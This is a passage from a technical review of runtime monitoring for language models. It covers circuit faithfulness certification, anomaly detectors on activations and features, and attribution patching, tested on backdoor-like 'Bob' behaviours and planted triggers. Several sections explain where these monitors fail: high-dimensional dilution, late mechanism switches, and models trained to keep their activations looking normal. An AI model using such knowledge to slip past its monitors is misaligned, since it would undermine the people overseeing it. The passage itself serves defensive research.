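Each term in the recovery score measures the behavior in one run, for example as the score for "True" minus the score for "False". Suppose this difference is 4 on the clean prompt 12 + 14 = 26 and −4 on the corrupted prompt 12 + 14 = 50. If patching the circuit's heads raises the difference on the corrupted prompt to 3, recovery is (3 + 4)/(4 + 4), or about 0.88. A recovery of 0 means that the patch restored nothing, and 1 means that it restored everything. The choice of corrupted prompt determines which components are tested. Changing the stated result tests the components that handle the result, while changing the name would test those that select the rule.

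Auditors report the score averaged over many prompts, though an operator could also compute it for one live input. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out that researchers usually publish this average without a margin of error, and proposes treating it like a poll result. The auditor states which inputs and interventions the claim covers, samples from them, and puts confidence bounds on the average. The method also covers claims that a simpler model, such as a causal program, matches the network under corresponding interventions.

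If every score lies between 0 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of tests:

n ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the margin of error, δ is the chance that the true average lies outside it, and the logarithm is natural. For 95 percent confidence, δ = 0.05 and log(40) is about 3.69. A margin of ±0.05 then requires 3.69/0.005, or 738 tests, and a margin of ±0.01 requires 3.69/0.0002, or about 18,400. Making the margin five times smaller therefore requires 25 times as many tests, and the number of tests doesn't depend on the size of the model.

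The formula assumes that the auditor fixed n in advance. An auditor who instead checks the result every hundred tests and stops when it seems good enough has many chances to stop on a lucky result. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at every sample size at once. The simplest version has a wider margin, about ±0.11 after 738 tests instead of ±0.05. A better version adapts to how much the scores vary and gives much tighter bounds when most of them are close together.

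Asiaee applied both versions to GPT-2 Small, a language model with about 124 million parameters, on a standard task called indirect object identification, in which the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For a circuit of 13 attention heads, the adaptive bounds certified an average recovery of at least 0.90 after 102 tests and at least 0.95 after 357. The simple bounds needed 1,875 tests to certify 0.90 and did not certify 0.95 within 2,000. Since the adaptive bounds need so few tests, audits should almost always include error bounds.

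Even tight bounds apply to an average over a stated distribution, not to any single input. An average of 0.97 could mean that every input scores 0.97, or that 97 in 100 score 1 and the other three score 0. In the second case, the circuit contributes nothing measurable by this score on those three inputs, and they can't be identified from the certificate. A trigger that occurs once in a million inputs would not visibly change the average.

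The interventions matter as much as the inputs. Asiaee also tested simplified versions of a small network that reads handwritten digits, by swapping parts of its internal state between images. One simplified version matched the original on 98 percent of trials when each part was swapped 10 percent of the time, but on only 56 percent when half the parts were swapped. The method makes the score reliable, but Asiaee is clear that it can't establish whether a description captures the real causal structure.

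### Many circuits for one behavior

The GPT-2 results suggest that more than one circuit can score highly. A circuit of three heads had an average recovery of 0.964, compared with 0.972 for the one with 13. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits that were as different from each other as possible. They searched GPT-2 for a small set of edges that performs the Mary-and-John task with everything else set to zero. Then they searched again, with a penalty for reusing edges from the first result.

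The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. Each produced the right name every time. The circuits from 20 such searches used 7,382 different edges in total, and only 11 of those edges appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues found pairs with low overlap on every other task they tried.

Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms are present and active in the model at once. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the circuits differ. When an optimizer selects a subgraph to do the task alone, the subgraph's success doesn't show that the intact model relies on it. The first and second circuits also share 96 edges, about twice as many as two random selections of the same sizes would, and those edges may be important. Removing the first circuit reduced accuracy to 46 percent, even though it left all but 96 of the second circuit's edges in place.

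Chen and colleagues looked for an essential core among the shared edges and found three edges that alone reach 86.7 percent accuracy. Deleting any one of the three from the full model has little effect, but deleting any two cuts accuracy to about 31 percent. Searches that excluded all three edges failed on the task as a whole but succeeded when the researchers split the task by the order in which the names appear. Even this core is therefore replaceable for each half of the task. If an auditor examines one circuit and judges it safe, the model may still contain other circuits that are sufficient for the task.

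### Different structure, same function

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a difference in circuit structure shows a difference in mechanism. They used a copying task in which the model has to produce "D" after "A B C D … A B C". They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They extracted circuits with ACDC, an automated method that removes edges when doing so barely changes the output. They extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75.

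Most of the difference in edges between circuits from different bands was noise from the extraction. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared about 37 percent of the edges that appeared in either, while two from the same band shared only 39 percent. The circuits were also nearly interchangeable. Edges that ACDC had selected for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands by 81 to 97 percent as much as on their own. In the four larger models, a core of edges common to most conditions recovered at least 99 percent of circuit performance. Makou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the model processes rare and common tokens by different computations, though their method can't detect differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

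They also found that source-level evaluation, a common way of scoring circuits, hides such problems. It keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit, so it includes much of the model that the circuit supposedly excludes. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges in the circuit. For the edges common to all five conditions in the largest model, accuracy was 0.12 at edge level and about 0.97 at source level, so an auditor who saw only the source-level score would think a badly incomplete description was nearly perfect.

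Finding no difference would mean little if the method could never find one, so Makou and colleagues built a positive control that has two real mechanisms and closely resembles the Alice and Bob model. One cue token at the start of the prompt makes a small transformer copy from the prompt, and another makes it ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of the seven, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall depended on feed-forward layers, which process each position separately.

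The method detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79 percent and circuits for different rules by 21 percent, compared with about 14 percent expected from their sizes alone. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This is encouraging for detecting a change of mechanism, but the conditions were favorable. The two rules ran on different kinds of component, whereas Bob's rule probably reuses much of correct addition. The researchers also knew which cue each prompt contained and extracted each circuit from many prompts of one kind, while an operator has a single prompt and no label.

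### One circuit, two mechanisms

The opposite error, treating two mechanisms as one, is also possible. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed two tasks in one dataset, addition and recalling which object is in which box, and ran a standard method that returns a single circuit. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for addition alone scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the box task, on a scale like that of the recovery score but without limits at 0 and 1. The circuit from the mixed dataset scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Its good scores did not reveal that it was a merger of two mechanisms, with nearly all its edges coming from the two tasks' separate circuits.

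This makes stray cases in the trusted set more serious for a runtime check. If some of Bob's sums get into the set, the circuit that auditors extract may include the components for Bob's rule. That circuit would pass the usual faithfulness tests, and the check would then accept Bob's later outputs as normal.

A carefully chosen set of examples for a single task may still mix mechanisms. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants that differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter. Each variant's circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. In seven pairs, neither circuit did. In the remaining 86, only one did, which could mean that one mechanism contains the other or that the two partly overlap. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that task but 0.27 on recalling the eighth. This is compatible with Makou and colleagues' finding,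 since changing how common a word is may leave the computation unchanged, while changing its position does not. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping examples by which edges seem to matter for each, then extracting one circuit per group. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test, and an auditor should too.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Auditors who keep the candidate circuit with the highest faithfulness score may not be keeping the one that best matches the model. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from four discovery methods on four language-model tasks. In 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, the circuit with the better score agreed less often with the full model's answers on new prompts.

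Geng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to what they call context distortion. When researchers replace the signals outside a circuit, the components inside it receive unfamiliar inputs and compute something different. A circuit may then score well because it tolerates the replacements rather than because it does what the full model does. To test this, they took 100 persistent wrong rankings and restored selected signals from the intact model, which reversed the ranking in 96 cases. Because they picked both the cases and the signals, this shows that distortion can cause the error but not how often it does.

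The size of the error depends heavily on the kind of replacement. Geng and colleagues made small and large edits to published circuits, without using a discovery method. With activations from other prompts as replacements, the score misranked 4 to 8 percent of the edited pairs on the language-model tasks, and the preferred circuit was worse by 1 to 4 percentage points on average. With zeros, it misranked 53 percent of pairs on one task, with an average loss of over 25 points. Their measure of agreement also comes from circuits run with replaced signals, so it doesn't directly measure the intact model either. It is still sound practice to use activations from real runs and never to choose between circuits on one score alone.

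### What a comparison of circuits can establish

An operator who extracts a circuit for each new input and compares its edges with those of the audited circuit can get both false alarms and missed changes in the same deployment. The edges may differ even when the mechanism is the same, since repeated extractions for one behavior can share well under half their edges. The mechanism may also change while the edges still match. Makou and colleagues cite work showing that the same attention head can carry different signals under different prompt templates, as a head that reads the name would carry different signals for Alice and Bob.

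Makou and colleagues recommend testing whether each circuit works in the other's conditions, extracting circuits several times, and keeping only the edges that appear in most extractions. Auditors can do this before deployment, but no operator could do it for a single output, because the study's 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, or roughly ten each. Faster attribution methods can score edges for a single prompt, but those scores vary a lot between inputs.

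A difference in edges can still be used as a statistical signal. The operator would apply one fixed procedure to the trusted set, measure how much the results vary, and raise an alarm only when a new input's result falls well outside that range. The positive control suggests that this could catch a switch to a wholly separate mechanism. Alternatively, the operator can keep the audited circuit fixed and test whether it is enough to produce the new output. That avoids extracting a new circuit each time, but the test would not reveal whether the model produced the output by another route.

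### Models built for auditing

Some researchers change the model so that its mechanisms are easier to describe. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers with most weights fixed at zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then connects to few others, which makes it harder for the model to spread one concept over many components. On 20 simple tasks in Python code, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall performance.

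One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has nine edges. An early layer computes two values at each token, one for whether the token is a quotation mark and one for whether the mark is single or double. A later attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. Removing everything outside the circuit preserves performance on the task, while removing only the circuit severely damages performance.

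Another circuit shows that a description this complete can let an auditor predict failures on inputs outside the original task, which is the kind of evidence needed to judge safety. The circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this mechanism alone that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

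The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, for both training and use. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. They have made a preliminary attempt to link a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, so that changes to a concept in the first carry over to the second. They also say that ablation is an imperfect test of their circuits, and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

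Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, went further and proved properties of a circuit with a solver, a program that either proves a statement or finds a counterexample. The circuit also closes quotation marks. It has three edges, leading from the input through one feed-forward layer and one attention head to the output. The proof covers a fixed list of 1,280 prompts and took 66.61 seconds. It establishes four things:

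- On every prompt, the circuit makes the same choice between single and double quotes as a short reference program.
- The choice does not depend on irrelevant content in the prompt.
- Each of the three edges is necessary for some prompts.
- No change of up to 0.01 in any of the circuit's final activations can alter the choice.

To do this, Somani had to alter the model. The starting model was the size of GPT-2 Small, with two of the usual functions replaced by ones that a solver can handle. Somani then removed its normalization layers, which rescale activations, and replaced two attention heads with short symbolic programs. Further training adjusted only how those programs feed into the rest of the model. General performance fell slightly, with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rising from 24.67 to 25.57 in the last stage.

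The greater loss is that the proof concerns a rebuilt circuit, and Somani does not claim that the original attention heads worked like the programs that replaced them. Earlier attempts to find a circuit in the existing model produced none that was both small and exact, though one was right on 511 of 512 new prompts. For the similar task of closing brackets, the only exact circuit used all 144 attention heads. The proof also does not cover prompts off the list, and the solver found a counterexample among them. An operator could easily check whether a prompt is on the list, but few prompts in real use would be.

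The solver proved what the three-edge circuit computes, but even for a listed prompt, the proof doesn't establish which mechanism produced the full model's answer. Somani removed both symbolic programs from the full model, including the one that serves as the circuit's attention head, and the model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. Another route to the answer already existed when Somani installed the programs, and the later training left it in place. That route apparently shares some parts with the circuit, because removing the entire circuit that Somani had first selected left only 710 correct answers.

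## Screening every output for unusual activations

The runtime check that takes the least compute does not need a circuit. The operator records the model's activations on the trusted set, works out what is normal there, and flags any new input whose activations look different. The check relies on the hypothesis, stated by Johnston and colleagues, that a model's activations will be statistical outliers when it produces an answer in an anomalous way. It is therefore indirect, because it measures how unusual the activations are and the operator has to infer whether the mechanism changed.

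### Recording and scoring

The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on every input in the trusted set and save its activations at chosen points.
2. Fit a statistical model to the saved activations.
3. On each new input, save the same activations, compute how badly they fit, and raise an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

Most detectors use the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads, adds to and passes on. In Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with 32 layers, this list has 4,096 numbers at every token position. Detectors often record it at the last position of the prompt, because the model produces its answer from there.

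The standard score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the new activations lie from the trusted average, relative to how much they normally vary:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the list of activations on the new input, and μ is the average list over the trusted set. Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each activation and a measure of how each pair varies together.

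Suppose there are only two activations, which are independent and have a mean of zero and variances of 4 and 1. The point (4, 0) scores √(16/4) = 2.0, while the point (2, 2) scores √(4/4 + 4/1), or about 2.24. The second point is nearer to the mean but more unusual, because a deviation of 2 is ordinary for the first activation and large for the second. The score also accounts for correlations. If both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.9, the point (1, 1) scores 1.03 and the point (1, −1) scores 4.47. Each activation is within its usual range at both points, but (1, −1) scores higher because the two normally rise and fall together.

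With 4,096 activations, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and a trusted set may have only a few hundred examples. In some directions the examples then don't vary at all, so the formula would divide by zero. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes the common remedy of adding a small constant to every variance before inverting the matrix. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, ignore correlations between activations within a layer, so they estimate only one variance per activation. That makes 200 examples workable, but such a detector would treat (1, 1) and (1, −1) as equally normal.

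### Local outlier factor and unseen features

The Mahalanobis distance treats the trusted set as a cloud around one average. Trusted activations may instead form several clusters, for example one for sums that carry a digit and one for sums that don't. The local outlier factor allows for this by comparing a new point only with its nearest trusted neighbors. In simplified form, the score is the new point's average distance to those neighbors divided by the neighbors' average distance to their own neighbors. A score near 1 is normal, and a much higher score means that the point is far more isolated than its neighbors are.

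For example, suppose one activation takes the values 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in one trusted cluster and 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 in another. With two neighbors, a new value of 1.4 has a local outlier factor of 8.4, because it is far from a very tight cluster. A new value of 20 has a factor of only 1.2, because gaps of that size are normal in the looser cluster. The Mahalanobis distance is instead larger for 20 (about 1.8) than for 1.4 (about 0.8), because 1.4 is closer to the overall average of 7.1.

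Another score counts the features that are active on a new input but were never active anywhere in the trusted set. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a list of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains that the top-k version keeps only the k most active features and sets the rest to zero, and that ideally each feature corresponds to a single concept. If 50 features are active on the new input and 47 of them were also active in the trusted set, the score is 3. The operator can then look up what those three features usually respond to, which is not possible with a distance.

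### What screening costs

Screening needs about one forward pass (one run of the network over the input), which the model has to make anyway to answer. Scoring adds little computation. For Llama 3.1 8B, a full Mahalanobis distance takes about 17 million multiplications per layer, or 540 million for all 32 layers, compared with the roughly eight billion the model needs to process each token. Min and colleagues measured throughput within 0.1 percent of normal with their monitor, which scores every layer once, at the end of the prompt.

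Screening features takes more computation, since a dictionary of 65,536 features requires about 270 million multiplications per token at each layer. A monitor that scores only the prompt can stop a response before the first word appears, but it can't detect a change of mechanism halfway through the answer. The operator could score every token instead, but this would take more computation for long answers and create many more chances for a false alarm.

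### Results on the Alice and Bob models

In 2023, Mallen and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read activations, to predict the model's answers to Alice's easy questions. They collected the probe outputs from every layer and computed a Mahalanobis distance on them. In these first tests, the best versions separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, found that the same method did significantly worse with the more varied names.

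Johnston and colleagues then ran a broader test with the varied names, on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They again fitted the detectors only to Alice's easy questions and tested them on hard questions from both Alice and Bob. Besides arithmetic, the tasks covered whether a city has more than 30,000 people, whether it lies in the Northern Hemisphere, whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, whether a review is positive, and whether an answer to a science question is right. Bob's rule differed by task; for city size, it was whether the city is in one of the ten most populous countries.

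| Task | Llama, average AUROC | Llama, best | Mistral, average AUROC | Mistral, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| City size | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Hemisphere | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
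| Implication | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Review sentiment | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Science questions | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

The table covers detectors fitted only to trusted cases, with each detector's scores combined across layers. The best detector for each model was near-perfect on arithmetic. On the other tasks, Llama's averages were all close to chance or below it. Its best result on those tasks was 0.74, on sentiment, although one detector reached 0.81 there at a single layer. The "best" columns overstate the performance an operator could expect, because an operator with no examples of the anomaly can't know in advance which detector will do best.

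The detectors did poorly on Llama partly because it never properly learned to answer differently for Bob on hemisphere, implication and science questions, which left little to detect. It did learn to do so on city size and sentiment questions, but the detectors mostly failed there too. Llama was less confident than Mistral in its Bob-like answers, but in a follow-up on these models, EleutherAI called Llama's behavior "unambiguously quirky". The group concluded that a model can develop anomalous behavior of practical importance that these methods don't reliably detect, and it made the work a lower priority.

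An operator who can wait for a batch of outputs can use a somewhat better detector. Johnston and colleagues also tested detectors that had access to the whole batch of unlabeled test cases. One of these, called quantum entropy, looks for directions in which the new activations vary more than the trusted ones, which would happen if many of the test cases shared one anomalous mechanism. It averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, compared with 0.816 and 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance. It could help someone review a day's logs, but it can't judge the first anomalous output as it occurs. It would also help less if each anomaly had a different cause.

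### Whether the detectors found the mechanism or the name

A high AUROC on these tasks shows that the activations differed between Alice's prompts and Bob's, but the difference may come only from the names. With the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, varying the names made detection no easier on any task except modular addition, and much harder on many.

Varying the names may not have removed the problem. Mistral failed to learn Bob's rule for modular addition, yet the detectors averaged 0.878 on that task and the best reached 0.999. The names differed but the model's behavior barely did, so the detectors were probably responding to the names. An experimenter could test this directly by training a model on both sets of names with the same rule for each. A detector that responds to mechanisms rather than names should then score close to 0.5.

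The detectors did not depend on Bob's answers being different. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.828 on questions where both rules give the same answer and 0.790 where they disagree. On Llama, the figures were 0.750 and 0.712. A runtime check has to work even when the answers match, but a detector that responded only to names would show the same pattern.

### Separation between the two groups

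One quantity predicts fairly well whether detection will work. Johnston and colleagues took the average activations for Alice's prompts and for Bob's, squared the distance between them, and divided by the total variance of all the activations:

S = |μ_Alice − μ_Bob|² / Tr(Σ)

Tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances. No detector performed well when S was below 0.01, which means the distance between the two averages was less than a tenth of the overall spread. Few performed badly when S was above 0.1, except on science questions. EleutherAI found less separation in Llama than in Mistral, which fits Llama's worse results.

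This is more useful for explaining past results than for predicting new ones, because computing S requires known examples of Bob's behavior. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that an operator could measure without such examples. The variance of the model's output scores was among the best candidates, but it accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in S.

Separation also helps explain why changing the scoring rule makes little difference. Johnston and colleagues found that, across tasks and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with that of the count of unseen features. On Llama, the three methods averaged 0.741, 0.762 and 0.737, respectively. EleutherAI also passed the activations through a normalizing flow, a network that reshapes complicated data into a simple distribution. The Mahalanobis distance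 did almost exactly as well on the result as on the raw activations.

These correlations concern whole tasks and layers, so they don't establish that the detectors miss the same inputs, but they suggest that an operator who runs three activation detectors shouldn't count on one to work where the others fail. The choice of layer matters more. In EleutherAI's runs on Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.635 over single layers on the city-size task but reached 1.000 when the researchers combined the layers. Min and colleagues found that the best single layer for detecting planted triggers ranged from layer 3 to layer 45, depending on the model and the attack, so they also combine all layers.

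### Using attributions in place of activations

An activation can be unusual without affecting the answer. Johnston and colleagues therefore also tried attribution features, estimates of how much ablating each attention head would change the answer. They applied the same scoring rules to these estimates. An irrelevant difference, such as an unfamiliar name that the model ignores, should then count for less.

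Attribution features did not consistently beat plain activations. With the local outlier factor, attributions averaged 0.850 on Mistral, against 0.846 for activations, and 0.730 on Llama, against 0.762. With the Mahalanobis distance on Llama, attributions were clearly worse, at 0.639 against 0.741. The gaps were much larger on individual tasks. With the local outlier factor on Mistral, attributions scored 0.957 on the implication task, against 0.513 for activations, but 0.432 on sentiment, against 0.658.

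Activations and attributions carry partly separate information. The performance of the Mahalanobis distance on activations had a correlation of 0.60 with that of the local outlier factor on attributions. In some cases the activation detector was at chance while the attribution detector did modestly better, and the reverse was much less common. But simple combinations did not help. In EleutherAI's Mistral runs, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.871 on activations alone, 0.850 on both sets of features joined, and 0.843 when the researchers averaged the separate scores from the two sets. Averaging probably dilutes a good detector with a bad one, and without examples of the anomaly an operator can't tell which detector is the good one.

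### The same mechanism on unfamiliar inputs

A new topic can look anomalous even though the model handles it in the approved way. In EleutherAI's plots of Mistral's activations on the city-size task, the direction of greatest variation halfway through the network separated Alice's prompts from Bob's. The next direction separated Alice's easy questions from her hard ones, perhaps because it tracked the size of the city. An anomaly score based on distance from the trusted average combines both directions, so a prompt with Alice's name about a small town can score as high as one with Bob's name about a large city.

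The science questions were a more extreme case, with "true" making up over 99 percent of the correct answers in the trusted set and "false" over 99 percent of those in the test set. A detector fitted almost entirely to one answer has little basis for judging the other, and even on Mistral the best detector reached only 0.642. Johnston and colleagues had not intended so large a shift, but an operator could easily create one by choosing trusted cases that are easy to verify.

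Surface changes also affect feature counts. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small version of GPT-2 on stories without typos and then tested it on stories with them. With a typo in every word, nearly 30 percent more features were active than on clean text. The whole rise should not be dismissed as a false alarm, because typos can disrupt the computation itself. When Suresh and colleagues put typos in 5 percent of the words in exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 66.7 to 51.0 percent.

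Min and colleagues measured their monitor's false alarms in a more realistic setting. They set its threshold to flag 10 percent of normal inputs, but in tests on models with planted triggers it flagged 12.5 to 15.7 percent of them, which they attribute to having only 200 reference examples. The reference examples also have to match the kind of input being checked. A general set of instructions did not work as a reference for email or programming questions. With matched examples, the monitor caught every instruction the researchers had hidden in the text of an email or programming question, at false positive rates of 13 to 19 percent.

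One response is to enlarge the reference set. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* that developers add harmless anomalies to the training data, so that similar inputs no longer stand out. They were working on a different problem, catching unsafe conversations of kinds that a safety classifier had never seen. The share caught rose from 39 to 45 percent when they added the Mahalanobis distance and a measure of how unexpected the text is. They could safely add a conversation to the reference set if it was harmless, but the operator of a runtime check would also have to establish that the audited mechanism produced the output, which is what the check is supposed to determine.

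Another response is to compare the model with a second model instead of an average. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary text. The score is the difference between the two models' activations. The reference model never sees a trigger during training, so it should match the suspect model on harmless prompts but fail to reproduce whatever the trigger sets off. Training takes about as much compute as a short round of instruction tuning, but the operator then has to run two models on every input. The method also relies on the reference model staying accurate on harmless topics outside its training text.

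### A different mechanism with ordinary activations

The opposite failure, a missed change of mechanism, is more dangerous, and it is more likely in large models. If d activations vary independently and follow a bell curve, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a normal input averages d, with a standard deviation of √(2d). Suppose Bob's rule shifts one activation by five standard deviations, which adds 25 to the squared distance on average. With 10 activations, normal inputs score about 10, give or take 4.5, so the shift is obvious. With 4,096, normal inputs score about 4,096, give or take 90, so the same shift is well within normal variation.

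An operator who knew which directions mattered could ignore the rest. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this on image classifiers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the useful directions differed for each kind of unfamiliar image, and finding them required examples of that kind. Using directions chosen for one kind made the others harder to detect.

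In one experiment, a classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. The Mahalanobis distance barely distinguished the dogs from the familiar images (AUROC 0.537), because the network had never learned features that separate dogs from cats. This is a failure if the goal is to detect unfamiliar inputs. But if the network processes a dog exactly as it processes a cat, the mechanism has not changed, and a runtime check on mechanisms should not flag it. The classifier's answer is still wrong, which is a reason to audit what the mechanism does with inputs it was not built for.

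A detector could also miss a late switch between mechanisms. EleutherAI suggested that the model might compute both Alice's answer and Bob's on every prompt and choose between them at the end. The activations would then be much the same under either name until the choice. The group's experiments on Mistral offer some support for this. When they swapped activations between prompts that differed only in the name, a connection between the last two feed-forward layers strongly affected which rule the model followed in several tasks. Finding that connection required known examples of Bob's behavior, so the method can't itself serve as a detector.

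Min and colleagues' monitor had similar limits. It was close to chance at predicting which questions a model would answer incorrectly, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.58, because such questions look ordinary at the end of the prompt. On Llama-3-8B, it caught only 43 percent of malicious code snippets hidden in programming questions, where code is expected, but all of those hidden in emails. No one was trying to evade the monitor in these cases. An attacker can also train a model to keep its activations looking normal, and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that activation-based detectors can fail against such models.

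## Tracing which components contributed to an output

Unusual activations matter to a runtime check only if they influenced the answer. Tracing methods estimate that influence for a single input. If they identify the components that pushed the answer toward "True" or "False", the operator can check whether those components belong to the audited mechanism.

### Estimating effects with a gradient

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from a reference run and measures exactly how much the output score changes. But each component needs its own run, and a large model has many components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

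Attribution patching replaces all of these runs with an estimate:

estimated effect = (reference activation − actual activation) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the output score changes as the activation changes, starting from its actual value. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the live input and save its activations.
2. Run it on the reference input and save those activations too.
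3. Work backward from the output score on the live run to get the gradient for every activation at once. This is a backward pass, which training also uses.
4. Apply the formula to each component, adding up the results if the component has several activations.

Suppose the live input is 12 + 14 = 36 under Bob's name, and the reference is the same statement under Alice's. Three components have activations a, b and c, which differ between the two runs. The output score is the score for "True" minus the score for "False", and it equals 3a + b² + 4σ(c) − 7. The function σ(c) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶜ) rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. The output score is about 4.0 under Bob's name and −4.9 under Alice's.

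| Component | Actual (Bob) | Reference (Alice) | Gradient | Estimated effect | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 4 | −4 | −3 |
| c | 6 | −1 | 0.01 | −0.07 | −2.9 |

The estimate is exact for a, because the score changes with a at a constant rate. It is somewhat too large for b and almost completely wrong for c. At c = 6 the curve is saturated, so a small change in c makes almost no difference. Patching changes c enough to lower σ(c) from nearly 1 to 0.27, but the gradient at c = 6 is too small to predict that drop.

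Choosing the reference is harder in a deployed model. The reference in this example is the same sum under the other name, so any component that ignores the name scores zero. An operator who doesn't know that the name matters can't construct that reference. The operator could instead use the average activation over the trusted set, which also avoids a second run for each input, but the scores would then reflect every difference from the average, including harmless ones such as larger numbers.

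In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda, who introduced the method, compares the compute it uses with that of exact patching in GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. Exact patching of every head separately at each of 100 tokens takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass uses about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching uses about 1/30,000 as much compute as exact patching.

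### Saturation, cancellation and missed components

Saturation is common in attention heads. A head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens it can attend to, and when one token has nearly all of that weight, the gradient is close to zero. Kramár and colleagues correct for this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. In the example, if σ(c) is the attention weight, the operator would compute its change from 0.998 to 0.27 and multiply by 4, which gives the exact effect of −2.9. Correcting all heads takes less computation than two forward passes.

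Kramár and colleagues found that the estimate can also miss a component when its direct effect on the output and its effect through later layers nearly cancel. Suppose a component adds 5.0 to the score directly and subtracts 4.5 through a later layer, for a true effect of 0.5. If the estimate overstates the second effect by 11 percent, the component appears to have almost no effect. To fix this, they repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. A model with 32 layers requires 32 extra backward passes, or about half as many if the implementation reuses intermediate results.

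For a runtime check, missing a component is worse than wrongly listing one as important. The operator can test the highest-scoring components with exact patching, which quickly shows which ones don't matter. But if component c in the example is the head that reads the name, its estimate of −0.07 puts it at the bottom of the list, and the remaining components may look like correct addition. As a partial safeguard, Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the low-scoring components and use the results to put a statistical upper limit on the effect of any missed component. This adds many more forward passes on a single prompt.

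How accurate the estimates are depends on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares estimated and exact effects in two models that control robots. In GR00T N1.7, the two had a correlation of 0.946. In π0.5, one kind of change to the input had the largest positive estimated effect, but exact patching gave a negative effect. An operator would therefore have to check the estimates, which take less compute, against exact patching on the deployed model before relying on them.

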